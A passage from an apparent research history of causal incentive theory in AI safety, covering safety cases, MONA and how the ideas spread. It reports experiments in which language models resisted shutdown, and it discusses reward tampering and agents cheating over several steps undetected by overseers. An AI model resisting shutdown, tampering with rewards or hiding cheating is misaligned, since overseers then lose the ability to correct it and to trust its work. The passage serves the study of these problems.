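The second claim, that debate rewards honesty, is about incentives. Everitt and colleagues had drawn debate as a causal influence diagram in 2019. The safety case also has a diagram, but its boxes contain claims, arguments and evidence, and its links show which statements support which. This suits people who must decide whether to trust a system, because they need to see where the argument could fail. A causal diagram could be part of the evidence for the second claim if someone showed that the trained system pursues the reward in the diagram.

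### Why so few people used it

One explanation is that the theory fits trained models poorly. The best evidence for this comes from the shutdown experiments on language models, where changing the wording of a prompt greatly reduced resistance in some models. The new wording did not change the graph, because the model could still interfere with its shutdown and solve more problems by doing so. The criterion allows an incentive in both cases, so a tester could not have used it to predict the difference.

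When the group's own members turned to language models, they kept the definitions and causal reasoning but ran behavioural tests instead of deriving the results from a graph. This is consistent with Carey's explanation that people seldom know enough about a system to apply the criteria.

Poor fit cannot be the whole reason, however. The 2021 interruption experiments used simple learning agents that suited the theory, and the predictions held. Nobody appears to have followed them up with the policy-gradient methods that companies use, although doing so required no causal model of a language model's goals. Christiano's objection that most useful systems would have the incentives anyway may have mattered as much as poor fit.

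The other explanation is that the ideas spread without the formalism. Farquhar led both the 2022 work on path-specific objectives and the 2025 work on MONA, a training method that makes an agent ignore later rewards. Shah and Farquhar describe MONA's main benefit as removing a model's incentive to cheat over several steps, even when its overseer could not detect the cheating. This is the same kind of incentive argument that Everitt and Hutter made in 2019, and readers can understand it without a diagram. Shah and colleagues also said in 2024 that causal research was informing process supervision, which is closely related to MONA.

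This evidence comes from one company and mostly from people who had worked on the theory, and Shah and colleagues did not say which result had influenced which method. Similar ideas also predate the diagrams. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wanted agents with no incentive to deceive, and in 2021 Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that the remedies for reward tampering were first proposed without formal causal analysis. An engineer who removes an incentive today may therefore not have been influenced by the program.

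Outside DeepMind, the people who clearly used the work also adopted its definitions. Hudson and Nayebi both needed the exact form of the three shutdown conditions to say which ones they had met. The graphical criteria were used less than this three-part definition, which doesn't depend on a graph and which a tester can partly check from a system's behaviour.
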